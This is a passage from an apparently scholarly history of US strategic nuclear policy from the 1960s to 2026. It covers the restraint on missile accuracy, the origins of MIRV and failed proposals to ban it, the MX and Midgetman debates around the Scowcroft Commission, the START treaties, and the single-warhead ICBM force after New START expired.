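Congress also refused to fund greater accuracy. In April 1969 Laird asked for money to make the Navy's new Poseidon missile significantly more accurate. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the programme, he withdrew the request later that year under pressure from the Senate. He tried again in the 1971 budget, and Congress removed the money. In 1970 the Pentagon also dropped a guidance system, in advanced development since 1968, that would have let a submarine's missile correct its course by sighting a star. The following year,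 plans for Poseidon's successor, Trident, included a similar system.

In October 1971 Senator James Buckley of New York proposed two amendments to pay for better Minuteman III and Poseidon warheads, explicitly for counterforce. The Pentagon opposed the extra money. In a position paper that Senator John Stennis read out, it warned that deploying such a weapon "might provide an incentive for the Soviets to strike first". Stennis remarked that the department rarely objected to amendments that would give it more money. The Senate rejected both amendments.

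Officials had reasons to say reassuring things in public during SALT, so their secret instructions are better evidence of what they intended. In top-secret planning guidance for fiscal year 1972, the secretary of defense told the services not to buy forces specifically to limit damage to the United States in a large nuclear attack. War plans could still use existing weapons for that purpose.

The restraint applied to new programmes designed to attack silos, but ordinary improvements continued. Laird had told Brooke in 1970 that Minuteman III's capability against silos was "relatively low". In August 1972 Philip Odeen, who worked for Kissinger, estimated that the United States could already destroy more than half of the Soviet ICBM force. He expected planned improvements to raise the share to almost 70 per cent in 1975. Laird's letter would have given little reassurance to a Soviet planner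 who made a similar estimate.

### Where MIRV came from

The most common explanation for MIRV is that the United States needed it to get through Soviet missile defences. Earlier multiple-warhead missiles dropped a cluster of warheads on one target, and a single large interceptor explosion might have destroyed several. A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, called a bus, which releases them one at a time on separate paths. The defence needs an interceptor for each warhead, and it cannot safely ignore a warhead as it could a decoy.

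John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, gave Congress a different account of the programme's origin. He said that planners in 1961 and 1962 found they had more aim points than Minuteman missiles, and that splitting each missile's payload would let them cover those points with fewer missiles. Laird also testified that Congress was already paying for research on MIRV before the United States discovered the Soviet defence around Moscow. *The Origin of MIRV* treats this testimony as strong evidence that the military's demand to cover more targets came first.

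The physicist Richard Garwin reconciled the two accounts by saying that McNamara wanted MIRV as insurance against a future Soviet defence, while the military wanted it because more warheads could destroy more targets. MIRV also helped McNamara in his argument with the Air Force over numbers, because he could offer more warheads instead of more missiles. His limit of 1,000 Minutemen therefore made MIRV more attractive. CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs* quotes a weapons laboratory's 1976 history, which called MIRVs the "cheapest way to keep up" once the number of missiles was fixed.

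In late 1964 the Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs for both Minuteman and the missile that became Poseidon. The Navy had been designing its missile to reach defended cities, but the Pentagon now told it to try to make the missile capable of destroying hardened targets as well. By 1966 McNamara was recommending Poseidon for 31 submarines, at a cost of $3.2 billion over five years, partly as insurance against a heavy Soviet defence. He had also considered a worst case in which the Soviet Union would have 150 of its large SS-9 missiles by 1973, each with six accurate warheads, and could aim 900 warheads at American silos. He thought this unlikely but wanted to prepare for it.

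The 1972 ABM Treaty limited Soviet defences, which removed most of McNamara's reason for MIRV but not the military's. The first MIRVed missiles were already in service by then.

### A short time to stop the tests

Radars and other sensors can detect a missile releasing its warheads during a flight test, but once the missile is in a silo, satellite images cannot show whether it carries one warhead or ten. A ban monitored from a distance therefore had to come before either side had tested enough to trust the weapon. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) called that moment the "point of no return".

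The United States first tested a MIRV in August 1968. It had made seven Minuteman tests by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the next year. That summer a House subcommittee held hearings on moratorium resolutions sponsored by 113 members. The subcommittee found no firm evidence that either side had passed the point of no return, and urged the administration to give a MIRV freeze high priority in SALT.

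The subcommittee did not expect a ban to be easy to police. The Soviets might release only one warhead in each test, launch from deep inside their territory, or surround the warheads with chaff to confuse American radars. The subcommittee wanted further agreements on how each side could conduct missile tests, and it did not want the United States to give up MIRV unilaterally.

Foster told the subcommittee that American MIRVs were stabilising because they ensured retaliation would get through Soviet defences. Supporters added that the warheads were too small to threaten a first strike. This argument held only if the warheads stayed fairly inaccurate, so the restraint on accuracy made MIRV easier to defend. Critics replied that accuracy would improve, and that by then nobody would be able to count the warheads. Several witnesses also objected to the Pentagon's attempts to make Poseidon better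 at hitting hard targets, which were hard to reconcile with the claim that it was only for retaliation.

Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing the number of launchers and banning MIRVs and missile defences. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), Smith's agency expected that 400 SS-9s could eventually send 3,200 accurate warheads at Minuteman. Even Laird agreed in June 1969 that a ban was in the American interest, though he changed his mind by September. The Joint Chiefs opposed the plan because a moratorium required them to trust the Soviets. Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan, and told Kissinger in October that MIRV was the one issue on which he wanted to "hold the line".

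When the two delegations met in Helsinki for exploratory talks in late 1969, neither raised the subject of multiple warheads (MIRVs). The following March Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, argued for keeping open the option of a MIRV ban. He wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers 1970) that a ban combined with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. In April the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Senator Brooke's non-binding resolution urging an immediate suspension of the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons.

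### The offers of April 1970

In response to this pressure, the administration offered the Soviets a MIRV ban at the Vienna talks, and the Soviets made their own offer.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Ban | No ban |
| Production | No ban | Ban |
| Deployment | Ban | Ban |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American offer would have let the United States stockpile a weapon it had nearly finished testing, while the Soviets could not have tested one. The Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and the United States could not have checked what their factories were making. Under either offer, a country with tested MIRVs could have broken the agreement quickly.

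The American demand for on-site inspection made agreement even less likely, because the Soviets had always resisted foreign inspectors at military sites. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Washington also wanted to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, limit their improvement and have early warning radars dismantled. These demands had some logic, since the Pentagon feared that the Soviets might turn air defences into missile defences. But both Kissinger's scientific advisers and an outside advisory committee under John McCloy thought that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors.

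Kieninger concludes that Kissinger added the inspections to make sure Moscow refused. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration a "positive public posture", which supports this reading. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled Kissinger joking that Moscow was smart to propose banning something only the Americans had. Nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's plan in 1969, but by the summer of 1970 the United States had finished its tests, and a ban on testing would only have preserved its lead.

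### The Soviet answer

The United States deployed Minuteman III in 1970 and Poseidon in 1971. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973. Kieninger dates the first Soviet deployment on ICBMs to 1974, while *The Origin of MIRV* dates it to 1975. Deployment on submarine missiles followed in 1978. The new Soviet ICBMs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, were larger than Minuteman and could carry more or heavier warheads. Both supporters and opponents of MIRV had warned the House subcommittee in 1969 that this greater capacity would eventually give the Soviets the advantage.

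The SS-18 was the largest Soviet missile. By about 1980 the Soviet Union had 308 of them, and the newest version could carry ten warheads of roughly half a megaton each. The United States had 1,054 missiles in silos, of which 550 were Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and 504 were older missiles with one each.

The Soviets needed 2,108 warheads to aim two at every American silo. With ten warheads on each SS-18, this took 211 missiles. With only one warhead per missile, it would have taken about 500 more ICBMs than the 1972 freeze allowed them, so a MIRV ban combined with the freeze would have ruled out such an attack by ICBMs.

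The number of American missiles surviving a Soviet attack would have depended on how accurate the Soviet warheads were. If each warhead had a 60 per cent chance of destroying the silo it was aimed at, two warheads per silo would have had an 84 per cent chance, leaving about 170 American missiles. If the warheads missed by 50 per cent more, about 470 would have survived. The physicist Pavel Podvig has since argued from Soviet records that American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of these missiles. Even the more accurate warheads would not have threatened American submarines at sea, but they would have given each side a stronger reason to launch its land-based missiles early.

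According to Arms Control Wonk, Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Yet he had known of the danger by July 1970, when he sent Nixon a memorandum explaining that American silos would become vulnerable once the Soviets deployed MIRVs too. He was more concerned about the 200 to 300 long-range missiles that the Soviets were adding each year, and MIRVs were the response he had ready.

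By March 1973 Kissinger was warning a colleague that equally good Soviet MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again". That year he tried to limit them by proposing a freeze that would have let the United States keep MIRVs on its ICBMs but stopped the Soviets from testing theirs. He privately called the offer "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974, as Kissinger recalled in *The Detente Dilemma*, Brezhnev was willing to accept 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger held out for a wider gap and did not get it. In November the two governments provisionally agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, which was far too high to make silos safe.

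Brendan Green and Austin Long defend the reasoning behind MIRV in Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016). They argue that American officials feared the nuclear balance would appear to favour Moscow without MIRV, which might unsettle allies and invite coercion. In the same volume, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that the Soviets built MIRVs largely to catch up with the Americans, and that early limits would have made the rivalry much less dangerous. Green and Long explain convincingly why Washington wanted the weapon, but they are less convincing on whether it was worth having once the Soviets had it too. Arbatov and Dvorkin's argument depends on Moscow accepting a ban while it was behind, and Nixon never made an offer that would have tested this.

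### Why the decisions differed

Accuracy had a narrower group of supporters than MIRV. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force wanted to attack silos, but Packard worried about SALT, and enough members of Congress opposed the accuracy programmes to deny them money. MIRV appealed to almost everyone who controlled a weapons budget. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) attributes much of MIRV's success to the different benefits that different groups saw in it. McNamara got a way to hold down the number of missiles, the services got more warheads, and Nixon got an American lead while the Soviets were building more launchers. The State Department and Smith's agency could argue against MIRV but not stop it.

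MIRV was also harder to stop because it was further along. Packard could postpone the Mark 19 with little disruption because it was still a proposal without its own funding. The United States had already flight-tested MIRV before Nixon took office, and each further test made a ban less useful to the Soviets.

Limits on MIRVs would have been easier to verify than limits on accuracy, because each side could watch the other's MIRV tests but satellites could not photograph the accuracy of a guidance system. If verification had decided the matter, the United States would probably have restrained MIRVs instead of accuracy. But it could hold back on accuracy without an agreement and start again whenever it chose, while a MIRV ban was worth much less to Washington unless the Soviets accepted one too. Restraint on accuracy was therefore easier to begin, but it depended on budgets and promises that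 a later administration could change.

### The return to accuracy

Laird began to change course after Nixon signed the SALT agreements in May 1972. Without telling the White House, he asked Congress for $20 million towards higher-yield warheads for Minuteman III and Poseidon. When the New York Times reported a shift towards hard-target weapons, Brooke asked Nixon to repeat his assurance. Brooke argued that the United States could not build weapons it was pressing the Soviets to forgo. If both countries built them, he warned, they might add more missiles or adopt plans to launch on warning of an attack.

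Odeen, who reviewed the request for Kissinger, largely agreed. He wrote that its main purpose was to destroy silos, whatever other reasons the Pentagon gave. He estimated that 1,000 Minuteman IIIs with improved accuracy would leave 115 of 1,600 Soviet silos intact if the missiles carried their existing warheads, and 35 if they carried the larger ones. Such an attack would take more than 2,000 warheads, and Soviet submarines and bombers could still devastate American cities. He also rejected the idea that the United States should answer a threat to its own silos by threatening Soviet ones, writing that "survivability is the response to counterforce, not more counterforce."

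However, Odeen's paper also described the spread of counterforce weapons as largely inevitable, because American accuracy kept improving and Soviet missiles could carry such heavy payloads. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie disputed this view of technology in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), arguing that missiles became more accurate because organisations wanted accuracy and paid for it. The refusals of 1969 to 1971 partly support MacKenzie's argument, since they delayed particular programmes, but they did not stop Minuteman from improving.

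Another White House official thought Odeen's paper was slanted and wanted the reply to Senator Brooke "fuzzed up enough to deprive him of an issue". An early draft for Laird to sign promised Brooke that no new programme would be superfluous or provocative, "and, in particular, none of a first strike character". The final text, which the White House aide Richard Kennedy (1972) sent to the Pentagon in *Senator Brooke's Letter*, left out the first-strike clause. The omission shows that the administration had become less willing to rule out a first-strike force in writing, though it does not prove that anyone wanted one.

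James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in July 1973, made the change openly. He started programmes to improve missile accuracy, and early in 1974 he announced war plans with smaller, more selective attacks. In remarks reproduced in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, he argued that Soviet missiles could now attack selected targets other than cities, so the United States needed "a comparable capability". Greater accuracy would also let a president destroy a military target with a smaller warhead and kill fewer people nearby. In March 1974 he told the Senate that the submarine missile was no longer mainly "an anti-city missile".

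Packard's reason for waiting had also weakened considerably. The SALT agreement limited neither accuracy nor MIRVs, and the Soviets were now testing MIRVs on missiles that could carry far more than Minuteman. Pentagon officials feared that the Soviets would gain politically if they could threaten American silos and the United States could not threaten theirs.

Schlesinger said that he did not want a first-strike capability, and according to the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II* he had long been preoccupied with strategic stability. His case for selective attacks justified more accuracy against airfields, depots and command posts, but it was a weaker justification for accuracy against silos. Odeen had reported in 1972 that the Pentagon's own targeting study cast doubt on whether an attack on Soviet ICBMs could work as a limited option, since the Soviets might fire their remaining missiles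 before losing them. The stronger reason for threatening silos was to match the Soviets, whose leaders could use the same argument. At the Moscow summit in June 1974, Brezhnev criticised Schlesinger's policy as a threat to Soviet forces.

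## The Scowcroft Commission and the single-warhead missile, 1983-1992

The Air Force hoped to improve accuracy mainly through the MX, a ten-warhead missile it began developing in the early 1970s. Engineers expected half of the warheads to land within about 400 feet of their targets, and each had a yield of about 300 kilotons. By the formula for kill probability, a silo with a 70 per cent chance of surviving a Minuteman III warhead in 1972 would have had about a 5 per cent chance of surviving one from the MX.

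If an MX missile sat in an ordinary silo, the Soviets could destroy its ten warheads with one or two of their own, which would give both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. Carter and Reagan both looked for a safer way to base it, and the search ended when a bipartisan commission advised the country to move towards single-warhead missiles.

### Hiding the missile, then crowding it

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter chose to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Trucks would move each missile among 23 shelters so that the Soviets could not tell which one held it. To be sure of destroying all 200 missiles, which would carry 2,000 warheads in total, the Soviets would have had to use at least 4,600 warheads, one for each shelter. Their whole ICBM force carried just over 5,000 warheads in 1983.

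The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which Reagan later appointed to settle the matter, judged that the shelters would have protected the missiles reasonably well. But they needed so much land that many local people opposed them strongly. They also depended on a limit on Soviet warheads. The SALT II treaty, which Carter signed in 1979 and the Senate never ratified, capped the number of launchers and the number of warheads on each missile. Without those caps the Soviets could have added warheads, and the commission was not sure that the United States could add shelters for less than the Soviets would spend.

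Reagan scrapped Carter's shelters in October 1981. He first proposed putting some MX missiles in existing silos as a stopgap, but Congress objected that this did nothing to protect them. In November 1982 he proposed the opposite of Carter's plan, with 100 missiles in 100 very strong silos packed close together. The silos were close together so that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones arriving behind them, an effect engineers called fratricide.

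This would work only if the silos were so strong that one warhead could not destroy two of them, and nobody had yet shown that this was possible. Scientists did not fully understand fratricide, and the Soviets might have avoided it by timing their warheads to explode together. Critics nicknamed the plan "dunce pack", as the security scholar Steven Miller recalled in *Leaning on Scowcroft* (1983). On 7 December the House voted 245 to 176 against any money for producing the MX. Congress still provided funds for engineering and flight tests, but withheld them until the administration found a more credible way to base the missile.

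### What the commission recommended

Reagan set up the commission on 3 January 1983 under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had been President Ford's national security adviser. Its senior counsellors included Kissinger, Laird and Schlesinger, who had all helped shape the missile force it was trying to repair. It reported in April that "stability should be the primary objective" of weapons programmes and arms control.

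The commission thought the government had made the problem "virtually insoluble" by asking too much of one weapon. The government wanted a large, accurate missile that it could deploy quickly, in a single type of base, and that would survive a Soviet attack without help from bombers or submarines. The commission proposed using one missile to meet the immediate military need and another to provide survivability, and using arms control to reduce the threat to both.

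It recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos to meet the immediate need. The Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of their ICBM force, while the entire American ICBM force could not do the same to them. The commission feared that this imbalance might encourage Moscow to threaten Western Europe with a conventional or limited nuclear attack. It argued that the Soviets had signed the ABM Treaty only because the United States was building a missile defence, and that they would have little reason to give up their large missiles if Washington cancelled the only new ICBM it could deploy that decade. Cancelling the MX would also suggest a lack of will, since it had already cost more than $5 billion and four presidents had called it important.

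The commission argued that even if the old silos were vulnerable on their own, the Soviets would struggle to destroy them and the bomber bases in the same attack, because missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive much sooner than ICBMs. If the Soviets launched both at once, the submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the ICBMs hit the silos, and the president could fire the MX in between. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, most of the alert bombers would escape after the ICBM launch was detected. This was a good reason to doubt that the Soviets could plan a clean surprise attack. In the first case, however, the MX would be useful only if a president decided to fire it within minutes, which is the kind of pressure that stable forces are supposed to remove.

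For the longer term, the commission recommended a single-warhead missile weighing about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX. Full-scale development would begin in 1987, and the first missiles would enter service in the early 1990s. The commission wanted the small missile to be accurate enough to attack hardened Soviet targets, so it was not the purely defensive kind of weapon that Schelling had described. It would contribute to stability because an attacker could gain little by destroying it.

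### Why one warhead makes a poor target

An attacker that aims two warheads at a silo destroys more warheads than it uses if the silo holds ten, but fewer if the silo holds only one.

A mobile missile takes even more warheads to destroy. Suppose a launcher can drive across open country at 30 miles an hour and has ten minutes' warning. It could be anywhere within five miles of its starting point, an area of about 79 square miles. If a warhead can wreck any launcher within one mile, it covers about three square miles, so the attacker needs at least 25 warheads to be sure of destroying the launcher. If a warhead can wreck a more fragile launcher from three miles away, the minimum falls to three. This is why the commission was especially interested in hardened launchers, which could stay on military reservations in peacetime, while ordinary trucks would have had to spread across the country.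 Grouping launchers at one base loses some of the advantage of mobility, because the same warheads can cover the area where all of them might be.

These calculations favour the defender only if the attacker's supply of warheads is limited. Miller pointed out that the Soviets could easily offset a small single-warhead force with their existing MIRVed missiles. The small missile therefore depended on the commission's plan for arms control.

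Earlier agreements had mostly limited launchers, because each side could count them by satellite. Those limits rewarded each side for putting as many warheads as possible on each missile. Doing so also saved money, since a few large missiles need fewer guidance systems than many small ones. Reagan's 1982 proposal for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) would have allowed 5,000 warheads on 850 missiles, or nearly six on each. A country that chose single-warhead missiles would have reached the missile limit with only 850 warheads. The commission asked Reagan to reconsider the missile limit and wanted agreements to count warheads of roughly equal yield instead. It also thought that encouraging safer types of forces mattered more than cutting warheads quickly, because cuts that left too few launchers could make a first strike easier.

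One proposal, made in a September 1983 letter to Scowcroft published by the Reagan Library, was for a guaranteed yearly reduction in missile warheads, with a penalty for new MIRVs. A country adding a new MIRVed ICBM might have to destroy three old warheads for each new warhead. But arms control required Soviet agreement, and in December the Soviets refused to set a date for further talks after American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe.

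### A first-strike missile in the name of stability

Reagan accepted the recommendations on 19 April. The obvious objection was that the commission had explained why large missiles in fixed silos were dangerous and then endorsed 100 of them. By Schelling's standards the MX was about the worst weapon available, since it threatened Soviet missiles in their silos and might not survive a Soviet attack.

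The commission replied that 100 MX missiles did not carry enough warheads to attack every hardened Soviet ICBM. That was true of all 1,400 or so Soviet ICBMs, but most of the warheads were on just 638 of them, the SS-18s and SS-19s. A Soviet planner would have noticed that 1,000 MX warheads were enough to aim one at each of those 638 missiles and a second at more than half of them. The limit of 100 made a disarming strike less plausible than Carter's 200 would have, but the MX still threatened the missiles that carried most of the Soviet ICBM warheads.

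The commission's better reply was that a one-sided threat was destabilizing. If only the Soviets could destroy the other side's silos, they might take more risks in a crisis. But Odeen had argued in 1972 that the answer to such a threat is better protection, and his objection still applied. Even if Washington needed to match the Soviet threat for political reasons, the MX would not make American silos any less vulnerable.

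Miller doubted that the three parts of the plan belonged together. Supporters of the MX would get their missile at once, while everyone else would get a promise to negotiate and perhaps a small missile in ten years. He questioned whether 100 MX missiles could push Moscow into an agreement when it had more than 600 comparable or larger ones, and noted that earlier arms agreements had survived large differences between the two forces. The MX would also replace relatively new Minuteman IIIs rather than the older Minuteman IIs, which weakened the case for it as a way to modernise an ageing force.

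The conservative Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) welcomed the small missile as a way to strengthen deterrence, but only if the Air Force based it where it could survive an attack.

### What Congress paid for

Reagan planned to put the first 50 MX missiles in the silos of one Minuteman squadron at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming and the second 50 in those of another squadron there, according to the American Presidency Project's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the Recommendations*. Congress allowed production to start but later restricted the funding. In 1985 Reagan asked Congress to lift those restrictions. *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* claimed that putting the missiles in old silos would improve "the prospects for global stability".

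Congress released some of the money but decided the same year to allow only 50 MX missiles in silos until the administration found a safer base for the rest. The first entered service in 1986, and all 50 were in place by the end of 1988. Congress could have paid for 100, and its main complaint was the vulnerability of the silos, so the cap fits this history's definition of restraint. It was a compromise, though, because the 50 missiles carried 500 of the most accurate ballistic missile warheads the country had built.

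To get the other 50 missiles, Reagan proposed keeping them on trains. The trains would wait at Air Force bases in peacetime and move onto the national railway network in a crisis. A surprise attack could have caught them all at a handful of known sites. With several hours' warning they would have been very hard to find, but Soviet leaders watching trains full of missiles leave their bases might have concluded that the United States was preparing to attack. President George H. W. Bush later planned to move the 50 existing missiles from their silos to trains.

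### Midgetman

The small missile soon became known as Midgetman. By July 1983, people in Congress and the press were accusing the Air Force of undermining it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983) called these allegations false and suspected that some were meant to derail the MX. Miller had seen little enthusiasm for Midgetman in the Pentagon.

Contractors nevertheless built a working missile and a heavy, low-slung vehicle to carry it, designed to hold firm against the ground in a nuclear blast. The first test flight failed in 1989, and a second succeeded in 1991.

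Midgetman's main problem was its cost per warhead. Under the commission's plan, 100 MX missiles in existing silos would cost $14.6 billion over five years, in 1982 dollars. That came to less than $15 million for each of 1,000 warheads, not counting earlier spending. Estimates in the late 1980s generally put 500 Midgetman missiles at $40 billion or more, which is at least $80 million per warhead. Fifty new MX missiles on trains would have supplied the same 500 warheads for perhaps a quarter to a third as much. MX was cheaper because ten warheads shared a rocket, a guidance system and a crew, while each Midgetman warhead needed its own.

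Supporters could answer that the cost per surviving warhead mattered more. Suppose MX warheads cost $25 million each and one in ten survived an attack, while Midgetman warheads cost $80 million each and half survived. Each surviving warhead would then have cost $250 million on the MX and $160 million on Midgetman. The case for Midgetman was harder to make against submarines, which already carried about 5,000 American warheads and were likely to remain well hidden for a long time. The commission wanted Midgetman partly as insurance against a Soviet breakthrough in finding submarines, but that insurance was expensive for a danger the commission itself considered remote.

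Bush cancelled Midgetman in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved. By then the United States could get a single-warhead missile much more cheaply by removing two of the three warheads from each Minuteman III. The modified missiles would not be mobile, but each silo would be a less valuable target. The cancellation is therefore better evidence of how much the government would pay for survivable missiles than of whether it still accepted the commission's reasoning. The government was willing to spend billions developing Midgetman while it feared a Soviet attack, but it would not pay to deploy the missile once that fear had eased.

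### From START I to START II

Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the first START treaty on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and, under its counting rules, 6,000 warheads. It also cut the number of heavy Soviet missiles from 308 to 154. The treaty counted warheads, as the commission had advised, but it kept a limit on launchers too and still allowed an average of almost four warheads on each. The *ICBM White Paper* puts the American cut in missiles and bombers at 30 per cent.

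Hard-line Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August. Their coup failed, but the government he returned to was falling apart. On 27 September Bush announced a series of steps he would take without waiting for a treaty. He withdrew American short-range nuclear weapons from land bases overseas and from ships, and took the bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert. He cancelled the mobile version of Midgetman and the plan to put MX missiles on trains, and asked Moscow to join him in eliminating all land-based missiles with more than one warhead.

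Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar steps. He took Soviet bombers and 503 ICBMs off alert, stopped work on a small mobile missile, and kept Soviet rail-based missiles in their garrisons. He also promised to go down to 5,000 warheads, 1,000 below the START limit, but he did not accept the ban on land-based MIRVs.

Both leaders could act quickly because they did not have to negotiate details or agree on inspections. For the same reason, either country could later have reversed the steps without breaking a treaty. Bush gave up less than he appeared to in some of his measures. START already required deep cuts, and the Minuteman IIs he took off alert were already due for retirement. Ending the mobile programmes saved money but left the MX in the silos that had worried Congress.

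In the January 1992 speech that cancelled Midgetman, Bush offered to scrap the MX missiles, leave one warhead on each Minuteman, and cut the warheads on American submarines by about a third if the former Soviet republics gave up their land-based MIRVs. Russian President Boris Yeltsin accepted the main idea, and the two signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned MIRVs on land, while letting each keep up to 1,750 warheads on submarines.

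Keeping MIRVs only on hidden submarines was good for crisis stability, and it also suited the United States. By the commission's 1983 figures, about 70 per cent of Soviet missile warheads were on land, while about 70 per cent of American ones were at sea. START II would have required Russia to dismantle the core of its force and, to stay near the treaty's warhead limit, pay for hundreds of new single-warhead missiles. The Senate approved the treaty in 1996, but the Russian parliament did so only in 2000, on condition that the United States kept the ABM Treaty. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which never took effect.

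Sceptics can reasonably point to the timing. The United States proposed its most ambitious limits on MIRVs only when its rival was too weak to exploit them and too poor to refuse easily. But the commission had recommended this direction in 1983, when relations were very bad, and START I took shape before the Soviet state collapsed. The end of the rivalry better explains why governments acted in 1991 and 1992 than why they chose to act against land-based MIRVs. They chose those missiles because officials had spent a decade arguing that they made a crisis more dangerous. Still, the episode is weak evidence that two evenly matched and frightened rivals would have made the same bargain.

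### One warhead each, two decades later

The United States retired the MX without START II, removing the last one from service in 2005. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but it did not ban MIRVs. The Obama administration decided to leave only one warhead on every Minuteman III and said this would make the nuclear balance more stable. The change also helped the country meet the new warhead limit while keeping more warheads on submarines. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, crews removed the last extra warhead at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana on 16 June 2014.

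Russia, by contrast, kept MIRVs on many of its land-based missiles and developed the Sarmat, a heavy ICBM that can carry up to ten warheads. AEI, a conservative research institute, says that Washington's rivals refused to match its reductions and that the American force is now too small to deter both Russia and China. The lack of reciprocity matters less for single-warhead silos than for the total number of warheads. An attacker aiming two warheads at each of the 400 American missiles would have to use 800 warheads to destroy 400, however many warheads each of its own missiles carried.

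New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that US and Russian strategic weapons then had no treaty limit for the first time since 1972.

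The single-warhead force has so far outlasted the treaty. As of early December 2026, the United States had announced no decision to put more warheads on its ICBMs, though it has kept the option open. In March the Air Force tested a Minuteman III with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, a test it had scheduled years earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (2026). The Air Force had planned to put one warhead on each Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman. But in The War Zone's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*, an official declined to say how many warheads the missile could hold.

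About half of the Minuteman missiles could carry three warheads, which would raise the ICBM force from 400 warheads to as many as 800. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to take considerable time, money and staff. Bombers could add hundreds of weapons within days or weeks, and submarines could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads over many months. A government that only wanted more warheads quickly would therefore do better to add them to bombers and submarines.

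CSIS argues for returning MIRVs to Minuteman on grounds of damage limitation, warning that as China's arsenal grows, the United States may lose the ability to threaten Russian and Chinese nuclear forces at the same time. Michaela Dodge (2025), in *Political Objectives, Nuclear Forces, and the Enduring Value*, also values the missile's spare capacity as a hedge, because the country cannot produce new warheads soon. Both arguments support keeping the ability to add warheads more clearly than adding them now. If each missile carried three warheads, an attacker could once again destroy three by aiming two at a single silo.

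The Pentagon may be moving away from the premise behind the CSIS proposal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) cites reports that a strategy review will put less weight on damage limitation by long-range forces and more on limited nuclear strikes in regional wars. Negotiated limits look further away. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen in November, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. But AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept a limit, since it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than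 5,000 each.

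## The counterforce weapons and war plans that continued

The United States kept planning to destroy Soviet nuclear forces in a war during the same decades in which it capped Minuteman, gave up a nationwide missile defence and designed a single-warhead missile. It also got much better at finding and hitting those forces. Nixon, Carter and Reagan each signed a secret directive on how to fight a nuclear war. The Navy learned to follow Soviet missile submarines, and in 1990 it deployed a submarine-launched missile accurate enough to destroy hardened silos. Several historians conclude that the United States never really accepted mutual vulnerability, and the records they cite are hard to dismiss.

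### What three presidents ordered

Military targets had dominated the US war plan since SIOP-62, although McNamara's public talk of assured destruction left many Americans with the impression that their missiles pointed mainly at cities. Some of the Pentagon's own analysts doubted that hitting military targets could save the country. According to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020), the analyst Ivan Selin advised David Packard in May 1969 that a major programme to limit damage was not feasible because the Soviets would respond to it. A study group had warned that Moscow would probably see such a programme as a bid for a first-strike capability. This reasoning influenced what the Pentagon bought, but had much less effect on how it planned to use the weapons it already had.

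Nixon disliked having only enormous attacks to choose from. In January 1974 he signed NSDM-242, which called for smaller options, and Schlesinger issued detailed guidance that April. A president would be able to order a limited or regional strike, spare Soviet cities while keeping them under threat, and try to stop the war early. If that failed, a major attack was meant to keep the Soviet Union from recovering as a great power, partly by damaging about 70 per cent of the industry that supported its military. Soviet nuclear forces remained an important target, and planners had to prepare attacks for use either before or after a Soviet launch. McNamara had judged American forces by how much of Soviet society they could destroy, but planners now also had to consider whether an attack would end the war and which country would recover from it.

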